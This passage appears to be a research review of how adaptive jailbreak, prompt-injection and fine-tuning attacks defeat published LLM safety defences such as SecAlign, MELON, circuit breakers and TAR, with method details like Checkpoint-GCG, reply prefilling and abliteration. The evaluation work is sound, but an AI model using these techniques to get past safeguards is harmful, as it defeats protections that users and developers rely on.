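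The evidence that attacks transfer better between more similar models is mixed. Within a model family, transfer increased with similarity (a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.78 with one outlier included). Between families, the correlation was slightly negative, yet AnchorRep is meant to stop attacks from unrelated models.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after AnchorRep. The first results column covers the transferred suite, which Wertheizer and colleagues checked by hand. The other columns cover attacks they ran directly on each model, with 100 requests per attack.

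| Model | Transferred GCG | Direct GCG | Embedding attack | PAIR | AutoDAN | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.49 → 0.43 | 2 → 2 | 68 → 40 | 50 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 50 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.02 → 1.14 | 76 → 40 | 82 → 40 | 76 → 66 | 76 → 2 | 58 → 58 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.87 → 0.00 | 86 → 54 | 94 → 88 | 54 → 40 | 48 → 10 | 70 → 56 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.14 → 0.95 | 42 → 10 | 90 → 86 | 20 → 18 | 0 → 0 | 14 → 12 |
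| Phi-3-medium | 1.34 → 0.00 | 54 → 42 | 60 → 52 | 48 → 38 | 76 → 64 | 48 → 48 |

(AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by repeated mutation and selection. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once.)

AnchorRep lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 direct tests and raised it in none, so it does more than block previously generated attack strings. Its protection varied by attack, though. On Vicuna, it eliminated the transferred successes and cut AutoDAN's success rate from 48 to 10 percent, but the embedding attack's rate fell only from 94 to 88 percent. A company that keeps its model's weights private might reasonably discount the embedding result, since that attack needs the weights, but it could not discount TAP, which uses only ordinary text and still succeeded on 56 percent of requests.

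Wertheizer and colleagues call the direct tests white-box and adaptive. The tests are not adaptive by the stricter definition, because they use existing attacks that nobody redesigned for AnchorRep. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with both the defended model and its anchor might be able to tailor an attack to the defence, but they leave a full attack of that kind to future work.

The transferred suite also seems to have been weak. On undefended Vicuna, the suffixes built on Vicuna itself succeeded only 5 percent of the time, while the direct GCG test succeeded 86 percent of the time. For Phi-3, the two figures are 1 and 54 percent. Wertheizer and colleagues used different implementations of GCG for the two tests, which may explain the difference. In any case, some of the gap between transferred and direct results comes from a better search rather than better access.

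A weak attack suite can misrank even undefended models. Before any extra training, transferred attacks succeeded against Vicuna about a twelfth as often as against Mistral, yet Vicuna was more vulnerable to direct GCG, the embedding attack and TAP.

The suite also did little to rank AnchorRep against other defences. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained four of them, including circuit breakers, on Llama-3 and Mistral. On Mistral, four of the five methods ended up between 1.0 and 1.9 percent. On Llama-3, all five ended up between 0 and 1.1 percent, but the undefended model had started at only about 1.5 percent. The methods differed more clearly in usefulness. Circuit breakers turned 77 percent of Llama-3's replies to harmless prompts into gibberish, while AnchorRep turned none. That is a good reason to prefer AnchorRep to that particular circuit-breaker model, but it is not evidence that AnchorRep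 is more robust. Wertheizer and colleagues report direct attacks only for AnchorRep, so its rank under stronger attacks is unknown.

### SIRL, where the weakest method stayed weakest

Moving from transferred to direct attacks does not always change the ranking. Shen and colleagues tested both kinds on SIRL (Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning), which needs no human labels and trains a model to prefer the answers it is most confident about. SIRL measures confidence by entropy, which is low when most of the probability for each next token falls on a few candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy was 0.48 for safe refusals under attack and 1.16 for harmful answers. SIRL therefore has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards the ones with the lowest average entropy, which are mostly refusals.

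Shen and colleagues compared SIRL with DPO, RLHF and supervised fine-tuning on written refusals. They report the share of attacks each model resisted, which the table converts to attack success rates averaged over the 20 transferred attacks.

| Model | No extra training | Supervised | DPO | RLHF | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 13.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
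| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.1% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 13.4% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 0.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning was the weakest of the four training methods on three models and nearly tied with RLHF on the fourth. Shen and colleagues then ran GCG, PAIR and a random search directly against each trained model. They describe supervised fine-tuning as consistently the weakest under these attacks, which succeeded against it 30 to 54 percent of the time. There must be at least one exception, since they also mention that random search broke one comparison method 84 percent of the time. GCG succeeded against DPO at most 10 percent of the time, close to its 0 to 6 percent against SIRL.

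So the fixed test, which takes little effort to run, was enough to identify the method to avoid. This fits the point that a successful attack in a fixed test is solid evidence of weakness. The correct result was not guaranteed, though, since another method could have resisted the old prompts and then done even worse under a direct search. The supervised models may also have been unusually poor examples of their method. On Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning reduced the score on a mathematics test from 66 to 24 percent, which suggests that the training damaged the model generally.

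The transferred results were a less reliable measure of how safe the best method was. Transferred attacks succeeded against SIRL 1.3 and 0.1 percent of the time on the two Qwen models, but random search run directly on those models succeeded 11 to 29 percent of the time. The first table was therefore useful for choosing between methods but badly misleading about whether SIRL was safe enough to deploy.

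### Public prompts and training data

The best argument for fixed suites is that most real attackers copy prompts that others have posted and never search for new ones, so a model that resists circulating prompts is protected against most of the misuse it will meet. This assumption about attackers is plausible because copying takes no skill, but only data on actual misuse could confirm it.

Critics reply that developers can train on the same prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that this inflates scores without improving robustness, and that developers can optimise against a public judge in the same way. The objection isn't very strong if the aim is only to block prompts already in circulation, because a model trained to refuse a popular template does refuse it. But attackers have no reason to keep sharing a prompt that has stopped working, so a good score on last year's prompts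 is poor evidence of robustness to this year's. Rankings can also mislead, because if only method A's training data happened to include the test prompts, A's lead over method B may have nothing to do with the method.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrails, which are separate classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs or outputs. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on 1,300 public prompts, classifying 91.0 percent of them correctly, but it classified only 33.8 percent of 145 new prompts correctly. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the new prompts were also harder because they hid the harmful intent in context, while the public ones tended to state it openly. Results for a classifier also may not carry over to safety-trained chat models.

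Even a well-matched set of new prompts would be an imperfect check for contamination. If training on public prompts also gives some protection against similar new ones, a model that trained on the test could still do well on the new prompts.

Test designers have two main ways to make it harder for developers to train on the exact test. JBDistill regenerates its prompts, and SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and releases it in versions. These tests still don't adapt to the model being tested, so a method that only moves the weakness somewhere else can get an excellent score even on new prompts.

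## Tests where the attacker knows part of the defence

A fixed test suite contains no information about the model under test, but an attacker who makes more effort can usually get some by reading the paper on a defence, guessing which open model a company started from, or watching how the model replies. The term "gray-box" can cover all these kinds of information. They help the attacker in different ways, and some are much easier to get when the developer has released the weights.

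| What the attacker knows | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Only if the company names it or the attacker guesses | Usually, because developers tend to name it |
| Published design | If the company has described it | Usually |
| Training checkpoints | Not without a leak | Rarely, but an approximation may be possible |
| Output probabilities | Only if the interface returns them | Yes |
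| Replies | Yes, with an account | Yes |

A prompt injection attacker who plants text in a stranger's email doesn't normally see the model's reply, but they can practise on their own account first.

### Checkpoint-GCG

In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used training checkpoints to audit StruQ and SecAlign, which both train a model to ignore planted instructions. They retrained each defence on three open models and gave the auditor the final weights and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor therefore had more than ordinary white-box access, but the attack didn't rely on knowing how either defence works.

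Yang and colleagues' attack, Checkpoint-GCG, starts on the undefended model, where GCG easily finds a suffix that works. The search on the next checkpoint starts from that suffix, and so on up to the final model. They used between 91 and 127 checkpoints per model, mostly from the points where training was changing the weights fastest, and allowed up to 1,000 search steps on each. The planted instruction was to print a set word, and an attack succeeded if the reply began with that word.

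The baseline was ordinary GCG on the final model, run once with the usual 500 steps and once with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used on the same prompt. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 prompts, with StruQ first and SecAlign second.

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26 vs 6 | 50 vs 12 | 100 vs 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 vs 18 | 90 vs 22 | 100 vs 96 |
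| Qwen2-1.5B | 48 vs 32 | 52 vs 32 | 90 vs 84 |

SecAlign beats StruQ in every comparison, so the ranking doesn't change. Its lead shrinks, however, from 38, 68 and 20 points in the equal-step test to 12, 4 and 6 points with checkpoints. The last two gaps are two and three prompts out of 50, which is close to a tie. Some of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because ordinary GCG already broke StruQ on Mistral 90 percent of the time and left little room for improvement. A developer choosing between the two would still pick SecAlign, but should not expect it to stop an attacker who searches well.

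An outsider who plants text often doesn't know the rest of the prompt, so Yang and colleagues also looked for single suffixes that work on many prompts. They built each suffix on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. Checkpoint-GCG's suffixes succeeded 75 to 90 percent of the time against SecAlign and 88 to 99 percent against StruQ, and SecAlign again held up better on every model. On prompts from a different dataset, the suffixes for Llama succeeded 40 percent of the time against SecAlign and 96 percent against StruQ, so the near-ties in the table don't hold for every kind of attack.

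Some of the earlier optimism about these defences came from a testing error. The SecAlign paper reported that GCG succeeded on Mistral 15 percent of the time against StruQ and 1 percent against SecAlign. Yang and colleagues used the same 500 steps and got 88 percent against StruQ and 18 percent against SecAlign. They found that the original code optimised suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another, which probably explains much of the difference. Both defences did worse in the new tests, but SecAlign's lead grew from 14 percentage points to 70.

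*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the original tests also relied mainly on one planted instruction, which is the one used in the table above. When Yang and colleagues tried 20 different instructions against SecAlign on Llama, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80 percent of the time and ordinary GCG with the same number of steps succeeded 15 percent of the time, so the advantage of using checkpoints is not specific to one instruction.

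### Why a path through checkpoints helps

On a well-defended model, GCG's usual starting suffix (a row of exclamation marks) and all nearby suffixes give the target reply a probability near zero, so the search has very little to guide it.

The checkpoints break this hard search into many easier ones. Let f(s; θ) be the log-probability of the target reply, given suffix s and weights θ. If one training step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ′, then approximately

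f(s; θ′) ≈ f(s; θ) − η ∇f(s; θ) · ∇L(θ)

Here L is the training loss, and both gradients are with respect to the weights. Training is meant to make the target reply less likely, so the dot product should usually be positive and f should fall. But one step lowers f only a little, so a suffix that worked before the step is probably close to one that works after it, and a few token swaps may be enough to repair the old suffix. Yang and colleagues present this as a heuristic because it assumes that the best suffix changes gradually as the weights change, which is not guaranteed for text.

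The Checkpoint-GCG experiments support the explanation fairly well. Against SecAlign on Llama, the attack succeeded on 4 of 20 test prompts with five checkpoints and on all 20 with 102. When tested on the final model, suffixes from later intermediate checkpoints drew more of its attention away from the user's instruction and towards the planted text, even though the search had not yet reached that model. The method also raised the success rate of BEAST, an attack that uses no gradients, from 0 to 80 percent.

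Other improved starting points helped less. Starting GCG from a suffix that had already worked on a different prompt raised its success rate from 6 to 16 percent.

The attacker's extra knowledge doesn't make the final model weaker. The suffixes that Checkpoint-GCG finds would work for anyone who typed them, so ordinary GCG's success rate against SecAlign was low mostly because it failed to find suffixes that work.

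### From the auditor to a real attacker

Yang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge a defence by an attack that needs its private training history, because defenders can't predict the next good attack and giving an auditor extra information is a practical substitute for waiting to see it. The attack needs modest compute. At about three seconds a step, the average prompt took roughly two and a half hours of GPU time against SecAlign on Llama.

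Attackers can also attack without the checkpoints. Someone with the weights of both the base model and the defended model can average the two in varying proportions to create a series of artificial checkpoints. With 51 of these, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts. This works only if the developer has released the defended weights and the attacker can also get the base model, which is common for open models.

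An attacker with text-only access can build a suffix on a similar model. Yang and colleagues took a suffix from their SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta had built from Llama-3.1-8B with an updated version of the defence. It succeeded 64 percent of the time, while suffixes from ordinary GCG and suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models never did. Knowing the base model's family therefore helped the attacker a great deal here, which gives a company that starts from an open model some reason not to say which one.

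*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) broke StruQ and SecAlign without relying on checkpoints, using a white-box attack that targets the model's attention. The attack succeeded up to 70 percent of the time.

There is less evidence for jailbreaks. On a Llama model with supervised refusal training, using checkpoints raised GCG's success rate from 56 to 68 percent, with suffixes of only five tokens.

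### Knowing the published design

Knowing how two defences are designed can help an attacker equally against both, so their ranking does not change. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* adapted the GCG attack to the way StruQ and SecAlign structure their prompts. On one benchmark, this raised the attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points against both defences.

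R2D2 lost much more. This is the method that trains a model against GCG suffixes, and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked it with 50 harmful requests. Their standard prompt and suffix search succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent on Llama-2-Chat-7B. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular structure, a request followed by a suffix, and switched to a different structure. That alone succeeded 90 percent of the time, and adding the search brought it to 100. R2D2's huge lead had become a tie. (The two models have different origins, so this doesn't compare the training methods alone.)

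MELON gives a more direct measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. It is a run-time check on an AI agent, not a training method. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times, because the instruction then probably came from the material rather than the user. The check works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

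Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search to attack MELON, one of the twelve defences in their study. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defence. When they gave it MELON's paper and implementation, it soon found planted text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs that MELON compares, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

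Knowing about MELON raised the attacker's success rate by 19 points, from 76 to 95 percent. A fixed template had succeeded only 23 percent of the time, so much of the attacker's success came from the search and its feedback, which required no knowledge of MELON. The same search succeeded every time on the undefended agent, so MELON stopped 24 percent of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and 5 percent when the attacker did. Most of its protection against this search depended on secrecy. This result covers one agent, and a training method with no hidden step might lose less protection when the attacker knows about it.

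### Output probabilities

An attacker who can see a model's output probabilities can tell whether a failed prompt came close to working. OpenAI began returning some of these probabilities to customers in December 2023, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used them to guide a random search. The search changes a few tokens of a suffix at a time and keeps the change if it makes a compliant first word more likely. On GPT-4 Turbo, their prompt succeeded 28 percent of the time alone and 96 percent of the time with the search. The search also used far more queries, so the probabilities don't account for the whole increase.

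Anthropic did not return probabilities for its Claude models, which ruled out this search. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead reused suffixes from GPT-4, which succeeded on 0 percent of requests for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus but 96 to 100 percent for four other Claude models. They then tried an easier attack, using a feature of Anthropic's interface that lets the user write the start of the model's reply. This succeeded on every request for all the Claude models they tested, although the judge made a fair number of mistakes on Claude 2.1.

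These models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But two companies that both keep their weights private can still give attackers quite different information.

### Seeing earlier replies

Almost any attacker with an account can learn from the model's replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much this helps in 21 scenarios where a model does a routine task, such as reviewing expenses, and an attacker controls some of the text the model reads. The attacker is another language model with up to 15 attempts. It sees its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defending model starts afresh each time.

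Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Depending on the defender, the first attempt succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of contests, and at least one of the 15 attempts succeeded in 7.9 to 16.8 percent. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3 to 19.0 percent for the later figure.)

That rise reflects both the feedback and the 14 extra tries. Jain and colleagues separated the two in a smaller test on three of the scenarios, where every attacker had 15 attempts. Attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none. This still doesn't isolate the effect of the replies, because an attacker that can't see its own earlier attempts may keep repeating them. The benefit also varied by attacker, with Opus winning 11 of its 18 contests with the history and GPT-5.4 winning two of 18.

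In the main experiment, Opus and GPT-5.4 are better described as tied than ranked. After ten attempts, attackers had beaten Opus in 23 of 315 contests and GPT-5.4 in 21. After 15 attempts, the counts were 25 and 30, which reversed the order, but differences this small could easily be chance. Gemini did worst at every stage. The results can't rank training methods, because the experiment compared whole models from different companies.

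Attacks found this way tend to be specific to one model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, the sequences worked 67 percent of the time on the original defender but only 12 percent of the time on the other two.

### Does a secret design count as strength?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Nasr and colleagues and Yang and colleagues want the same standard for language models. A defender can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked design may mean training the model again. Attackers can also get past a defence without learning its secret, as the uninformed search did against MELON. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system, because otherwise the system may do well only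 because the testers didn't know about its defences.

Secrecy does stop some attacks. MELON stopped more attacks when the attacker didn't know about it, and two Claude models resisted every suffix transferred from GPT-4. A company that assumed every attacker had read its internal documents would misjudge how many attacks will succeed next month. Some secrets, such as a defence's random choices, work much like cryptographic keys. A version of MELON that picked a new neutral request for each run might lose less of its effectiveness if its design leaked.

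The case against counting secrecy seems stronger when ranking training methods. A company can keep almost any method secret, so the benefit of secrecy comes from the company's behaviour, and a rival method could gain it just as easily. Counting secrecy makes more sense when estimating the risk of a particular deployment, provided the company also reports the success rate for an attacker who knows the design. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests stacks of run-time defences, runs fixed attacks separately from attacks that use knowledge of the defences and their order, because the two kinds of test "measure different questions".

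## Attacks designed against one training method

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The USENIX Security conference accepted the study for 2026. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, whose developers had typically reported attack success rates near zero. These results are strong evidence that the defences fail against a determined attacker, but much weaker evidence about which defence is best.

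### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues used gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers, and chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model read the methods section of the defence's paper, then had 32 sessions of five attempts at each goal. The evolutionary search had up to 800 queries per scenario, and a separate language model rated the results from 1 to 10. This search probably relied more on feedback than on knowledge of the defence, since its standard instructions mainly covered the attacker's goal and the format of the exchange.

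Only the attack on RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, used gradients. The table gives the main results. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools to do office and travel tasks while an attacker controls some of the text it reads.

| Type | Defence | Test | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search | 95% |
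| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Printing a set phrase | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search | 71% |
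| Filter | Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search | 90% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Swapping one task for another | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret check | MELON | AgentDojo | Search | 95% |

(The AgentDojo figures are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that Meta-SecAlign is itself a model and the MELON test used Llama-3.3-70B.)

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can find inputs that the scorer wrongly counts as successes. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker repeated a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo it. This raised the score without testing the defence.

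The human testers competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and at least one person solved every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The humans could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them there might be a defence, so they succeeded through skill and feedback. Informed testers might have needed fewer attempts.

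The competition can't be used to rank the defences either. On four of the six models tested with Spotlighting, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Spotlighting may have made those models easier to attack, but participants also differed widely in skill and chose how often to submit, so the difference may have little to do with the defence.

### The three trained defences

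Circuit breakers failed on every HarmBench goal. StruQ failed in every case tested, on the same kind of task its developers had used. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reinforcement learning attacks mostly worked by making planted text look like a message from the system.

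Nasr and colleagues conclude from work on image classifiers that training against a fixed set of weak attacks does not protect a model against new ones. They argue that only methods that optimise attacks during training have produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack included. This explanation fits StruQ better than circuit breakers, whose training includes no attacks. The study left out R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training, the methods closest to what Nasr and colleagues recommend. R2D2's earlier failure against a redesigned prompt suggests that optimising attacks during training is not enough if the attacks are all of one type.

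### A tie is not a new ranking

The table's figures for Meta-SecAlign (96 percent) and circuit breakers (100 percent) come from different attacks, so they don't show that Meta-SecAlign is slightly more robust. The first comes from an evolutionary search for ways to hijack an agent, and the second from a reinforcement learning attack that seeks harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, and comparing defences was not their aim.

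Even if both methods faced identical attacks, near-total failure would be a collapse rather than a reversal. In a collapse, method A's large lead over method B under weak attacks shrinks to about zero under strong ones, but B does not move clearly ahead. A buyer who expects strong attackers should switch to B after a reversal, whereas a collapse only gives the buyer less reason to pay extra for A.

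Nasr and colleagues' results include one fair comparison of this kind. They attacked Llama-3.3-70B and Meta-SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of it, in the same way, both alone and with each of the other AgentDojo defences added. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for plain Llama and then for Meta-SecAlign.

| Added defence | Fixed template | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 vs 5 | 100 vs 96 |
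| Spotlighting | 28 vs 1 | 99 vs 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25 vs 4 | 100 vs 99 |
| Protect AI | 31 vs 6 | 94 vs 94 |
| PIGuard | 1 vs 0 | 61 vs 64 |
| PromptGuard | 35 vs 4 | 99 vs 95 |
| Model Armor | 33 vs 4 | 82 vs 82 |
| MELON | 23 vs 0 | 95 vs 84 |

Against the fixed template, Meta-SecAlign leads by 21 to 31 points in every row except PIGuard's. Against the search, that lead largely disappears, and the gap is at most four points in either direction, except with MELON. The order changes with PIGuard, but the three-point difference is only two or three of the 80 scenarios and could easily be chance. A buyer could still reasonably prefer Meta-SecAlign because it completed 73 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 57 percent for plain Llama, and the search typically needed more queries to break it.

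### Circuit breakers and the embedding attack

Circuit breakers had also failed in an earlier case, in 2024. Zou and colleagues had tested them against an embedding attack with no limit on the size of the changes, and reported that the attack succeeded 15.7 percent of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6 percent on a Llama-3 model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low because unlimited attacks of this kind always succeed eventually in other fields.

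They changed the optimiser, which had been very sensitive to its step size, and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. These changes raised the success rates to 57.2 and 51.7 percent. Both rates rose to 100 percent when they had the model write 20 replies over the course of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. A manual check found one false success among 20 replies and three false failures among another 20, so the judge did not obviously overcount successes.

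So roughly half of the increase came from a better search and the rest from checking more replies. Checking 20 replies is realistic for someone who has the weights and can rerun the model, but it makes the 100 percent not directly comparable with the original figures. A comparison with undefended models is fairer, and the same attack also succeeded every time on Llama-2, Vicuna and an older Mistral model. There is therefore no sign that circuit breakers offer extra protection against this attacker.

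Schwinn and Geisler call this level of access unrealistic for closed models and recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check. A company that keeps its weights private should worry more about the reinforcement learning result, which didn't require gradients. (That attack did use output probabilities, which many companies could withhold.)

### Attackers who retrain the weights

Someone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, and a little fine-tuning on harmful examples usually undoes ordinary refusal training. Some newer methods try to prevent this. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method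 to withstand the paper's rigorous red teaming.

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the tests on both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes in the attacks could change the conclusions.

Chance alone was enough to defeat RepNoise in some cases. Its original test code always presented the attacker's training data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the method, reports this sensitivity in an appendix. With one random seed the defence survived three passes through the attack data, and with another it failed after one pass at the same learning rate.

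Qi and colleagues tested a version of TAR meant to suppress knowledge useful for biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 percent. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60 percent, close to the original model's accuracy.

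Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks on both methods more reliable. When Qi and colleagues examined the failed attacks on TAR, they found enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler learning-rate schedule avoided this and made the attack succeed consistently. TAR's defence resembles gradient masking, since it seems to have disrupted the attacker's optimisation without removing the knowledge the attacker wanted.

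TAR's suppressed knowledge also largely returned after fine-tuning on data that didn't contain it, and RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. Without any retraining, the accuracy of a model protected by an early version of TAR rose from about 25 to over 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.

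TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the average result. Twenty of the attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it changes only a small number of added weights, and both broke the defence. A real attacker would choose LoRA, so these two results mattered most for security, but the average hid them.

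TAR also damaged the model. The updated version scored 5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, down from 74 percent, and often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

Each method's apparent lead over an undefended model mostly disappeared in the worst case. These results can't be used to rank TAR against RepNoise, because the two methods had different goals in the tests.

### More recent tests of retraining

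Later work found the same collapse with more methods. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open models and ran the same harmful fine-tuning for longer. In all 72 runs, the model's harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, was higher at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

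The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the Zephyr model throughout. But it began with a capability score of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for undefended Zephyr, so some of the protection may have come from making the model less capable overall. Each run used only one random seed, which is a weakness given what Qi and colleagues found.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned each attack instead of extending it. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. All 21 models in their main test, including one with circuit breakers, reached at least 0.74 on a similar scale. In a separate test of seven defences, four scored within 0.04 of the undefended model on two of the three base models.

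They also showed that testing against a weak attacker can make a defence look good. Against a short attack with only 2 percent harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Every version of Booster they tested scored at least 0.82 against the full attack. They had tuned the first version against the short attack, so it may protect against little else.

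### A reversal between SEAM and TAR

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found a real reversal in ranking between TAR, this time trained to preserve refusals, and SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities. Neither defence is designed to stop an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. One of the paper's attacks supplies the opening words of a compliant reply. The other, called abliteration, edits the weights to remove the refusal direction, the pattern of activations associated with refusing.

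The table gives success rates in percent on Llama-3.1-8B, with SEAM first and TAR second.

| Test set | No attack | Opening words | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 vs 5 | 6 vs 9 | 73 vs 26 | 73 vs 28 |
| AdvBench | 0 vs 4 | 7 vs 13 | 96 vs 62 | 88 vs 43 |
| HarmBench | 1 vs 29 | 10 vs 27 | 93 vs 33 | 87 vs 38 |

SEAM is safer than TAR in all six comparisons with unchanged weights, but less safe in all six where the attacker edits the weights. Some of the gaps are far too large to be ties. Their exact size is less certain, because another table in the paper gives TAR's abliteration rate as 68 percent on AdvBench and 77 percent on HarmBench. SEAM still does worse than TAR with those figures.

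The ranking here also depends on the attacker's effort. The full attack tries 96 settings per request and succeeds if any works. With 20 settings chosen at random, the attack still succeeded slightly less often against SEAM than against TAR, on both AdvBench (49 versus 52 percent) and HarmBench (56 versus 66 percent). But an attacker who first tested the settings on other requests and kept the best ten succeeded at least 93 percent of the time against SEAM on both test sets, and at most 61 percent against TAR. So the reversal on these test sets depends on choosing settings well, which takes little extra work.

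TAR's advantage came with a large loss of ability. It scored 47 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 63 percent for SEAM and 68 percent for the undefended model. A model that has lost that much ability may fail to give harmful answers because it has become worse at answering in general. A developer who releases weights could defend either choice, but one who chose SEAM based on ordinary prompts would probably be surprised by how easily it breaks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of protection for open models, because users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

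### Whether unlimited effort tells a buyer anything

One objection to these tests is that any defence can be broken with enough effort, so a test with no limit on effort can't help anyone choose a product. Nasr and colleagues reply that a test with ample computing power reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's limitations. A defence could still pass such a test if breaking it required an impractical amount of computation, as breaking good encryption does. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tested.

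This is a good reply if the question is whether to rely on a defence against serious attackers. But the objection is right when a buyer has to choose between two methods that both fail 100 percent of the time, because the reply doesn't help with that choice.

But the objection exaggerates the effort involved, because many of the successful attacks were well within an ordinary person's means, even if testers allowed unlimited effort. The search typically needed 37 queries to break Meta-SecAlign, and Qi and colleagues broke some defences by running the same attack five times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

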